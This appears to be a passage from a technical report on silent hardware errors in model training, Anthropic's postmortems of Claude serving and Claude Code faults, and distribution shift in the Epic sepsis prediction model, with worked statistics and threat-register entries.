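Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, trained models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of the calculations, and all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

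One wrong value changes every calculation that depends on it, so the researchers needed a way to separate new errors from the effects of old ones. They used two methods:

- **Computation synchronisation:** After each attention block (which relates words to one another) and each feed-forward block (which processes them individually), they compared the results and overwrote the defective node's values with the correct ones. This isolated the errors made within a block.
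- **Parameter synchronisation:** They let the defective node complete a whole training step, then replaced its weights with those of the healthy node. This isolated the errors made within a step.

Error rates measured with the first method differed greatly between nodes. In the forward pass through the attention blocks, an average of 2.9% of values were wrong on Node 11, 0.48% on Node 10 and 0.0016% on Node 1. Three nodes produced no errors in this experiment. On some nodes, the errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. Some wrong values were also far from the correct ones. In the worst case, on Node 9, they differed by an average of nearly 10 trillion times the correct value.

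The gradients changed much less. With the second method, the researchers calculated the highest ratio of noise to gradient on each node:

max over steps j of ‖g′ⱼ − gⱼ‖ / ‖gⱼ‖,

where gⱼ is the correct gradient in step j and g′ⱼ is the one from the defective node. The highest ratio on any node was 0.051, on Node 11. Noise of that size can turn the direction of the gradient by no more than three degrees. One possible reason for the contrast is that a relative error can be enormous when the correct value is close to zero.

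In a third experiment, the researchers left the errors uncorrected. The weights on the defective nodes gradually drifted away from those on the healthy nodes, while the loss stayed almost the same. Node 13 made no errors for about 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Most nodes drifted at a similar rate, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) then largely determines how fast the models separate.

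A different path can still lead to an equally good model. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an existing model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from defective nodes were about as accurate as the one from the healthy node. When a defective node's model differed from the healthy node's on the maths questions, it typically gave different answers to 35% to 42% of them. But changing the order of the training examples on healthy hardware changed 57% of the answers.

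The exception was a reading test called CosmosQA, where the loss suddenly jumped on three nodes. It recovered on Nodes 4 and 7. On Node 6, the jump came near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero, which is worse than guessing, while the healthy node's model scored 90.8%.

Each model in these experiments ran entirely on one defective node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a cluster with thousands of healthy nodes. However, the researchers saw no jumps in loss when they trained models from scratch, and they suggest that the models may have been too small or the runs too short. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real defective hardware, reports that the damage depends strongly on how stable training is. Larger models in that study produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns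 when a calculation has no valid result.

### What deliberate faults reveal

Researchers cannot choose where a defective machine will make its errors, so three studies from 2026 used fault injection, each with a different type of fault.

Altenbernd and colleagues imitated intermittent faults by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Faults in the backward pass did the most damage because they directly corrupted the gradients. Damage also depended on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 both without faults and with faults in one step out of 1,000. The loss was 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

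Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent faults, including those that cause errors only occasionally. They simulated the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU to find which wrong outputs a defect can produce without triggering the chip's protection. They reproduced these errors on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. The final perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was within 1% of the fault-free value in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the model and number format. Errors in up to 1% of training steps did not measurably change perplexity.

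The other runs either crashed or produced a model with a different perplexity. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

| Number format | Perplexity within 1% | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bf16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often, but engineers can at least notice a crash. FP16 runs were more likely to produce a bad model without crashing. When errors occurred in every step, the median perplexity of FP16 runs was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but one run in twenty ended above 192.

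Xia and colleagues injected transient faults into a small model. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in one part of the model. They recorded the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end, and the parts of the model ranked differently on these two measures.

An attention block compares a "query" from one word with the "keys" of others to find which words are relevant, then combines the "values" of those words. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps in loss but did the most lasting damage. The next calculation turns the comparisons into proportions between 0 and 1, which hides most of the corruption, but the model still attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. Faults in the values, the attention output and the feed-forward blocks caused larger jumps that faded. Faults in the backward pass were harmful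 almost everywhere.

Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found that faults there were among the most likely to crash a run. The size of the faults may explain the difference, because Altenbernd and colleagues limited each fault to a tiny part of the GPU, while the H100 defects that Tyagi and colleagues simulated could corrupt a whole patch of a matrix. In the latter study, faults in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs divided the error by 16.

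### Finding the error and repeating the work

The table compares five ways to find silent errors or the GPUs that cause them.

| Method | How it works | Extra running time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN check, tested by Tyagi and colleagues | Skips the update if the loss is infinite or NaN | Almost none | Wrong numbers that remain finite |
| Update check by Altenbernd and colleagues | Looks for sudden jumps in the size of updates and repeats the step | About 1% | Small jumps, unless the team accepts more false alarms |
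| TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues | Calculates queries and keys twice, checks other parts for abnormal growth, and repeats the step after an alarm | 1.65% and 6.76% on two models | 29% and 37% of faults in the forward pass |
| AEGIS, by Lei and colleagues | Compares results that training calculates twice anyway, and checks a sample of other calculations | 0.86% | One known faulty GPU, whose error lay outside the checked parts |
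| SDCHunter, by Zheng and colleagues | After a suspected error, repeats the same work on two groups of GPUs and compares them | About 3% during the first search | Errors that never arouse suspicion |

The overheads come from different hardware and models, so they do not rank the methods fairly. When Xia and colleagues tested the update check on their own models, it added 11% to 12% to the running time instead of 1%. With ten corrupted values per fault, it also removed less than half of the lasting rise in loss. But they were comparing a rival method with their own, and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors did.

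TrainSDC ended close to fault-free training even though it missed many faults, partly because it also makes gradients less sensitive to flipped bits. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. In an unscaled gradient of one millionth, exponent bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, that bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm. The highest exponent bit is still 0 in this example, so flipping it can still make the gradient far too large.

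Checksums are another option. For two matrices A and B and a column of ones, written 1, a correct multiplication satisfies

(AB)1 = A(B1).

Software can calculate both sides and compare them much faster than it can repeat the whole multiplication. Ma and colleagues tried this but could not detect errors reliably. Lei and colleagues explain that rounding in bf16 already makes the two sides differ, which hides small errors. By summing the more precise 32-bit results inside the GPU, they detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than they could with bf16 sums.

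Repeating a step helps only if the error does not happen again. Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues switched off fault injection during the repeat, so their results do not show what happens on a chip that stays faulty. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. If a GPU makes the same error twice, the results match and the check passes, which is another common-cause failure. Ma and colleagues propose avoiding this with a spare copy of the model that repeats a different machine's work at each step, so that the two calculations run on different hardware.

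### How injected faults differ from real ones

All the incidents Lei and colleagues found came from lasting defects and recurred on the same GPUs. The random, one-off flips in TrainSDC therefore do not represent the faults ByteDance encountered most often. Altenbernd and colleagues also injected faults at a far higher rate than companies report, to get results in a reasonable time.

Real errors also depend on the numbers in a calculation. Lei and colleagues found a GPU that failed only when the inputs to a multiplication lay in certain ranges. When the GPU repeated one calculation 920,000 times, it sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead of the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰. Flipping a fixed bit at random times would not reproduce this pattern.

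Injected faults may also differ from real ones in location. Zheng and colleagues examined in detail four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four failed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic on their general-purpose cores, but none failed in bf16 on the tensor cores, the units designed for matrix multiplication. Altenbernd and colleagues injected all their faults into 16-bit tensor-core instructions. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a GPU's matrix unit, so such faults do occur, but they may not be typical.

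Tyagi and colleagues model real defects more closely because they took their error patterns from the H100's circuits. They still had to choose how often each defect would cause an error, and they allowed only one faulty GPU at a time.

Experiments on real hardware are also biased, because they include only machines with known defects and because measuring the errors can change how often they occur. When Ma and colleagues corrected Node 14's results after every block, it rarely made errors, but when they corrected them only once per step, it made errors in every step. They think the more frequent pauses for correction reduced the load on the chips.

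### Lost runs, worse models and possible harm

Documented cases show that hardware faults can make training unreliable. In one case at ByteDance, engineers started training ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped again at different steps. In another case, a GPU miscounted the pieces of text to send to each part of a model, and the program crashed later, in correct code. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug in such cases. Sometimes a bug is the cause, as when Lei and colleagues found that an alarm came from an error in the training software. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using ordinary repetition to find a defect that shows in one step out of 10,000 could take as much computing as training three models.

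A training run affected by hardware faults can finish and still produce a worse model. Tyagi and colleagues gave their larger GPT-2 models two language tests and found lower accuracy even in some models whose perplexity was close to normal. A team that monitors only loss or perplexity could miss this drop in accuracy.

Much less is known about how these faults affect safety. Ma, Altenbernd, Tyagi, Xia and their colleagues measured loss, perplexity, weights and accuracy, but not whether a corrupted model gives more dangerous advice or refuses fewer harmful requests. Developers often use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse such requests, and the fine-tuning on Node 6 shows that a hardware fault can ruin a model at this stage. Damage that severe would be obvious before release. But many answers to the maths questions changed with little effect on the average score, so a smaller error could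 conceivably weaken refusals while accuracy stays normal.

However, changing the order of the training examples changed even more of those answers. Developers therefore have to test the finished model's refusals even if all their hardware works, and a good test would detect the problem whatever its cause. To find out whether defective hardware adds to the risk, researchers could teach the same model to refuse harmful requests on healthy and defective nodes, using several orders of examples on each, and compare the results. Until then, the register should mark the path to harm as unproven:

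| Column | Entry for a defective GPU |
|---|---|
| Threat | A GPU returns wrong results without an error signal |
| Class and point of entry | Technical fault; hardware, then the training run |
| Assumption it breaks | A GPU that passes its tests calculates correctly |
| Trigger | Particular inputs, operations or operating conditions |
| Error | A wrong value in the forward pass or a gradient |
| Failure, and any signal of it | A crash, or a worse model; often no signal |
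| Consequence for reliability | Lost computing time, long searches for the cause, lower accuracy |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | Weakened refusals and harmful answers; possible but not shown |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Repeated calculations and checks of the loss; a small error that recurs identically defeats both |
| Severity and likelihood | From negligible to a ruined model; about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours at ByteDance |

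## Software faults in serving Claude in 2025 and 2026

A well-trained model can still give bad answers if the software that serves it to users has faults. This software picks a server for each request, passes the text to the model and turns the model's output into words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of faults in this software. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers March and April 2026. In both periods, the service kept running, but some of its answers got worse.

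### Misrouted requests and stray characters

On 5 August 2025, routing software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for a coming version with a context window of a million tokens, meaning it could take in a million words and word fragments at once. The servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and inadvertently sent more short requests to the long-context servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

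These averages understate what some people experienced. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually did too, so a few users got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were rarely affected. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

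On 25 August, Anthropic introduced another fault through a wrong setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in some code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

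### How removing a patch exposed a compiler bug

The compiler bug has a longer history, which begins with rounding. Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, a 16-bit format with seven fraction bits, but part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits. A setting that is on by default lets the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, save time by carrying out some operations in 32 bits. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could disagree.

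Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4004 and token B has 0.4009. Near 0.4, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.400390625 and the tokens tie. In 32-bit arithmetic, B is ahead. Now suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4009, and the next keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. Neither token qualifies, so the best candidate disappears. This is a simplified illustration, but the result is the one that Anthropic describes. The rest of the story went as follows:

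1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally vanished when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a patch for this case.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, rewrote the code that selects tokens, and removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of release.
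3. Without the patch, a second bug came to light. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used a shortcut called approximate top-k. The shortcut should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

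Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company reversed the change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well. The bug was hard to diagnose because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search, which was fast enough by then.

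Removing the patch was reasonable given what the engineers knew, since the fault it was written for was gone. But a patch can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet, so analysts should list every workaround in the threat register as a safeguard. Before removing one, the team can run the system without it, over the full range of batch sizes and models, and compare the results with an exact calculation. This comparison would probably have revealed the fault here, because the faulty search gave correct results on ordinary processors.

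### Three changes to Claude Code

In 2026, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic found no problems with its models or with the API that other companies use to access them.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. A notice explained the change and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Many complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the old default.

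On 26 March, a change meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions introduced a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that the model can take account of why it made an earlier edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired, so the change was meant to delete old reasoning once at that point and leave the model less text to reread. Because of the bug, the deletion was repeated on every later turn, and the model kept only its latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

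The last change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. This model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, the line made the model worse at programming. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

| Change | When it affected users | Class | Reason for the class |
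|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Technical fault | The design called for short requests to go to other servers |
| Corrupted probabilities | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Technical fault | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely |
| Compiler bug | Late August to at least 12 September 2025 | Technical fault | The search lost tokens it should have found |
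| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Design fault | The setting worked as intended, but users wanted better answers more than faster ones |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Technical fault | The design called for one deletion |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Design fault | The software delivered the instruction correctly, but the instruction did damage |

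It is debatable whether the lower effort setting was a fault. People with simple questions benefit from quicker answers, and Anthropic knew roughly what it was giving up. It counts as a fault here because it did not suit most of the tool's users, and Anthropic itself called it "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but that promise does not cover a change to a default setting. The models did not change in March, but users who kept the new default got worse answers.

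### Why the tests missed them

Before a full release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system by hand, and gives it to a small group of users. In 2025, the benchmarks did not detect the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a program with a stray character may still pass its test if the model corrects the error a few lines later. Continuous quality tests on the servers that handled real traffic might have caught the misrouting, but Anthropic was not running them. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

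The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Like the December patch, this change hid a fault that nobody knew about. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

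The length limit passed several weeks of tests. Only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations did one evaluation show a 3% drop. Losses this small are hard to tell from chance. For two separate samples, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two versions. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). Anthropic did not publish its scores, so suppose the old version solves 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. Detecting the fall then takes about 2,900 trials per version. A fall of 0.8 points, from 80% to 79.2%, takes about 40,000.

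A fault that affects only some requests causes small falls of this kind. If misrouted requests succeeded 5 percentage points less often (another invented figure), the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.8 points in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. In early August, when 0.8% were misrouted, the rate would have fallen by 0.04 points, and detecting that would have taken about 16 million trials per version. Testing the long-context servers separately would have taken a tiny fraction of that number.

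Teams can also detect smaller falls in performance with the same tests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving both versions the same questions and counting only those on which the results differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the new version fails 65 that the old one solved and solves 35 that the old one failed. If neither version were better, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 0.2% of the time. Comparing only the totals, 800 and 770 correct, as if they were independent would put that chance at about 5%. If the versions disagree on a tenth of the questions, detecting this 3-point fall takes about 870 questions instead of 2,900. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could detect falls as small as 0.3%.

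*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so a team can also detect smaller differences by asking each question several times and averaging the results. However, repetition would not have exposed the caching bug if every test session ended within an hour.

### How typical such faults are

Silent failures are common in this kind of software, although nobody has measured their rate across providers. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied gateways, which are programs that pass an application's requests to several model providers. They sort failures by the layer where they arise and by whether they are loud or silent. A loud failure triggers ordinary monitoring, for example with a crash or an error code, while a silent one returns a success code with damaged content.

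Two of the five documented cases are silent. In one, a gateway mixed up the histories of conversations that ran at the same time. It preserved almost all of the context with five simultaneous conversations but only about 28% with 100, and every request still returned a success code. In the other, a gateway gave several tool calls the same number, so the receiving program joined their contents into one unusable text. The error message appeared only on the next turn and misled developers about where the fault was. The caching bug resembled the first case in that it damaged a conversation's history without an error message and did not show under light or simple testing.

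Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their five cases are too few to support that. They found two of the five in their own tests. They also excluded any report whose mechanism they could not establish, which probably removed many silent failures. Their row for failures in model behaviour is empty because they found no sufficiently supported report of a model "getting worse". Anthropic's 2025 account shows that such a complaint can have a specific cause outside the model.

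Larger samples exist for inference engines, the programs that run the model itself. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied five engines and found that more than 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved silent errors in two popular open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang. In 43.8% of them, the text looked normal but the model did worse on benchmarks. Numerical precision was the cause in 19.4%, and faults in the specialised programs that run on the chip were the cause in another 24.5%. Anthropic's compiler problem involved both kinds of fault. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% on a benchmark, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a misused attention setting.

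Gu and colleagues also built a tool that finds such errors without thousands of test questions. It runs the same input through the suspect engine and a slower, trusted one, and compares the numbers inside the model after each component. To separate bugs from rounding, it calculates

R = ‖suspect − exact‖ / ‖trusted − exact‖,

where "exact" is the trusted engine's result in full precision and the other two results are in low precision. (A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero.) If the suspect engine differs from the exact result only through rounding, R is close to 1. A component after which R rises and stays high probably contains the bug. On a set of real silent errors, the tool's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time.

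In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to early 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of the difference may arise because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But Chen and colleagues also note that users often noticed bad model output. Anthropic likewise learned of its faults in 2025 and 2026 from users.

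### What outsiders could check

Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts. The shares of misrouted requests come from its logs, and neither document gives the number of tasks that failed.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on 2026. It analyses 6,852 Claude Code sessions from one user's projects. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. From 30 January to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0 files per edit, and a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read.

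This supports the complaints but only partly fits Anthropic's explanation. The ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change Anthropic lists. Something else may have reduced quality in February, or the user's work may have changed. The ratio was also unstable, falling from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks of the period the analysis treats as good. In addition, the user ran many more sessions at once in March, and Claude wrote the analysis. The analysis attributes the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display and not how much the model thought.

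InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a workaround that improved the output, and InfoQ takes this as a sign that the length limit had reduced quality. But the workaround also targeted other problems, so it may have helped for other reasons.

Since the 2025 postmortem, outsiders have begun to monitor quality. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily test of Claude Code on programming tasks, which its operators set up in response to the postmortem. Such a tracker can detect a large drop in quality, but at 50 tasks a day it would need almost two months to collect 2,900 trials of one version, and the length limit was in place for four days.

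### From worse answers to possible harm

The documented damage was to reliability. Users got wrong characters, worse code and sessions in which Claude forgot things, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A programmer watching the screen can often correct these errors, but one user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated process nobody may notice them until several tasks later.

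Neither postmortem reports harm to people or property. Harm could follow where a model approves or blocks actions, such as another program's request to delete files or send a payment. Suppose the model correctly gives "block" a probability of 0.97 and "allow" 0.02. If the compiler bug removes the most likely token, the answer will probably be "allow". The model's ability to recover from a mistake hid the bug from the benchmarks, but it can't recover when the whole answer is one word. With the caching bug, an agent might work out that a folder holds the only copy of some records, lose that reasoning after the user's lunch break, and delete the folder.

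| Column | Entry for the compiler bug |
|---|---|
| Threat | The token search loses the most likely token |
| Class and point of entry | Technical fault; serving software |
| Assumption it breaks | The shortcut makes mistakes only among unlikely tokens |
| Trigger | Certain batch sizes and model configurations, once the December patch is gone |
| Error | The best token is missing from the list of candidates |
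| Failure, and any signal of it | A wrong word in the answer; no error message |
| Consequence for reliability | Bad answers that come and go, even for identical requests |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | A guard allows an action it should block; possible but not reported |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Benchmarks and a second guard; too few trials defeat the first, and shared servers the second |
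| Severity and likelihood | Depends on the action; Anthropic did not publish the share of affected requests |

A guard is easier to test than a programming assistant, because some of its answers should never vary. A team can regularly send it an action that it must always block, such as deleting a customer database, through the same servers as real requests. If a fault turns one answer in a hundred into "allow", 300 such requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one "allow", which is enough to alert the team.

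## Distribution shift in a hospital sepsis model

Anthropic's serving faults made answers worse while the model stayed the same. Distribution shift can make predictions worse even when neither the model nor its software has changed, because the data in use differ from the data the model was built on. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) identifies this shift as the cause of many prediction errors. It can happen well within the operational design domain, since an unusually full ward is still part of normal hospital work.

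The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because it is not obvious how much of its problems came from distribution shift. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs start to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. Epic's model reads a patient's electronic record several times an hour and calculates a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

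### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for everything the model reads about a patient, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and let y be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) is how often each combination of readings occurs, p(y) is how common sepsis is, and p(y|x) is the chance of sepsis for a patient with readings x. The last term, p(x|y), describes what patients with and without sepsis look like. Each kind of shift changes a different term:

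- **Inputs, or covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. A hospital cancels planned operations, so its remaining patients are sicker on average, but any given set of readings carries the same risk as before.
- **Outcome frequency, or label shift:** p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. A hospital stops accepting the most seriously ill patients from elsewhere, and sepsis becomes half as common. Patients who do have it look the same as ever.
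- **Relation, or concept shift:** p(y|x) changes. Doctors used to order a lactate test only when they suspected sepsis, and now order one for every new patient. The order no longer says much about the patient's risk.

The relation between clinical variables and sepsis can vary even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Part of that difference may come from the number of patients, since significance is harder to reach in a small group.

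The three kinds also overlap. When sepsis becomes rarer, the same readings imply a lower risk. If π is the old frequency and π′ the new one, the odds of sepsis for each patient change as follows:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a patient's readings correspond to a 10% risk of sepsis in a hospital where 6.6% of patients develop it. In a hospital where 3% of patients develop it, the same readings correspond to a 4.6% risk. A model from the first hospital used without adjustment in the second will overstate every patient's risk, although it will still rank patients in the right order.

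### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had not supplied data for the model's development. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%. The researchers counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, the hospital's own threshold.

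| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of stays with sepsis that the model flagged | 843 of 2,552, or 33% |
| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that it did not flag | 29,775 of 35,903, or 83% |
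| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays in which sepsis occurred | 843 of 6,971, or 12% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis.

Doctors may have caught some of the cases the model missed, and they were already treating many of the cases it caught. The most useful alerts are for patients with sepsis who still had not received antibiotics three hours after sepsis began. The model flagged 183 such cases, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

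### The same model where sepsis is rarer

The share of alerts that are right depends on the hospital as well as the model. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and sepsis frequency π, it is

positive predictive value = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)].

The table applies Michigan's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals. The second hospital is invented.

| | 6.6% have sepsis | 3% have sepsis |
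|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 22 | 10 |
| Missed cases | 44 | 20 |
| False alerts | 159 | 165 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 6% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the second hospital, staff have to examine about 18 flagged patients, rather than eight, to find one case of sepsis. They would hardly notice this from the number of alerts, which falls only from 181 to 175 because nearly all alerts come from patients without sepsis.

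### Alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The change was easy to see in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

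This was partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If everyone who stayed away had been too healthy to set off an alert, the share would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 must have come from new or sicker patients.

The inputs had clearly shifted, but the study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the rise in alerts does not show that more of them were wrong. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in alerts. Even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three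 to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many.

### Shift or design fault?

A shift between hospitals seems to explain the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 at Michigan. The model was trained on patients from three health systems and then applied to different patients in a fourth. A rival explanation is that Epic chose the wrong thing to predict.

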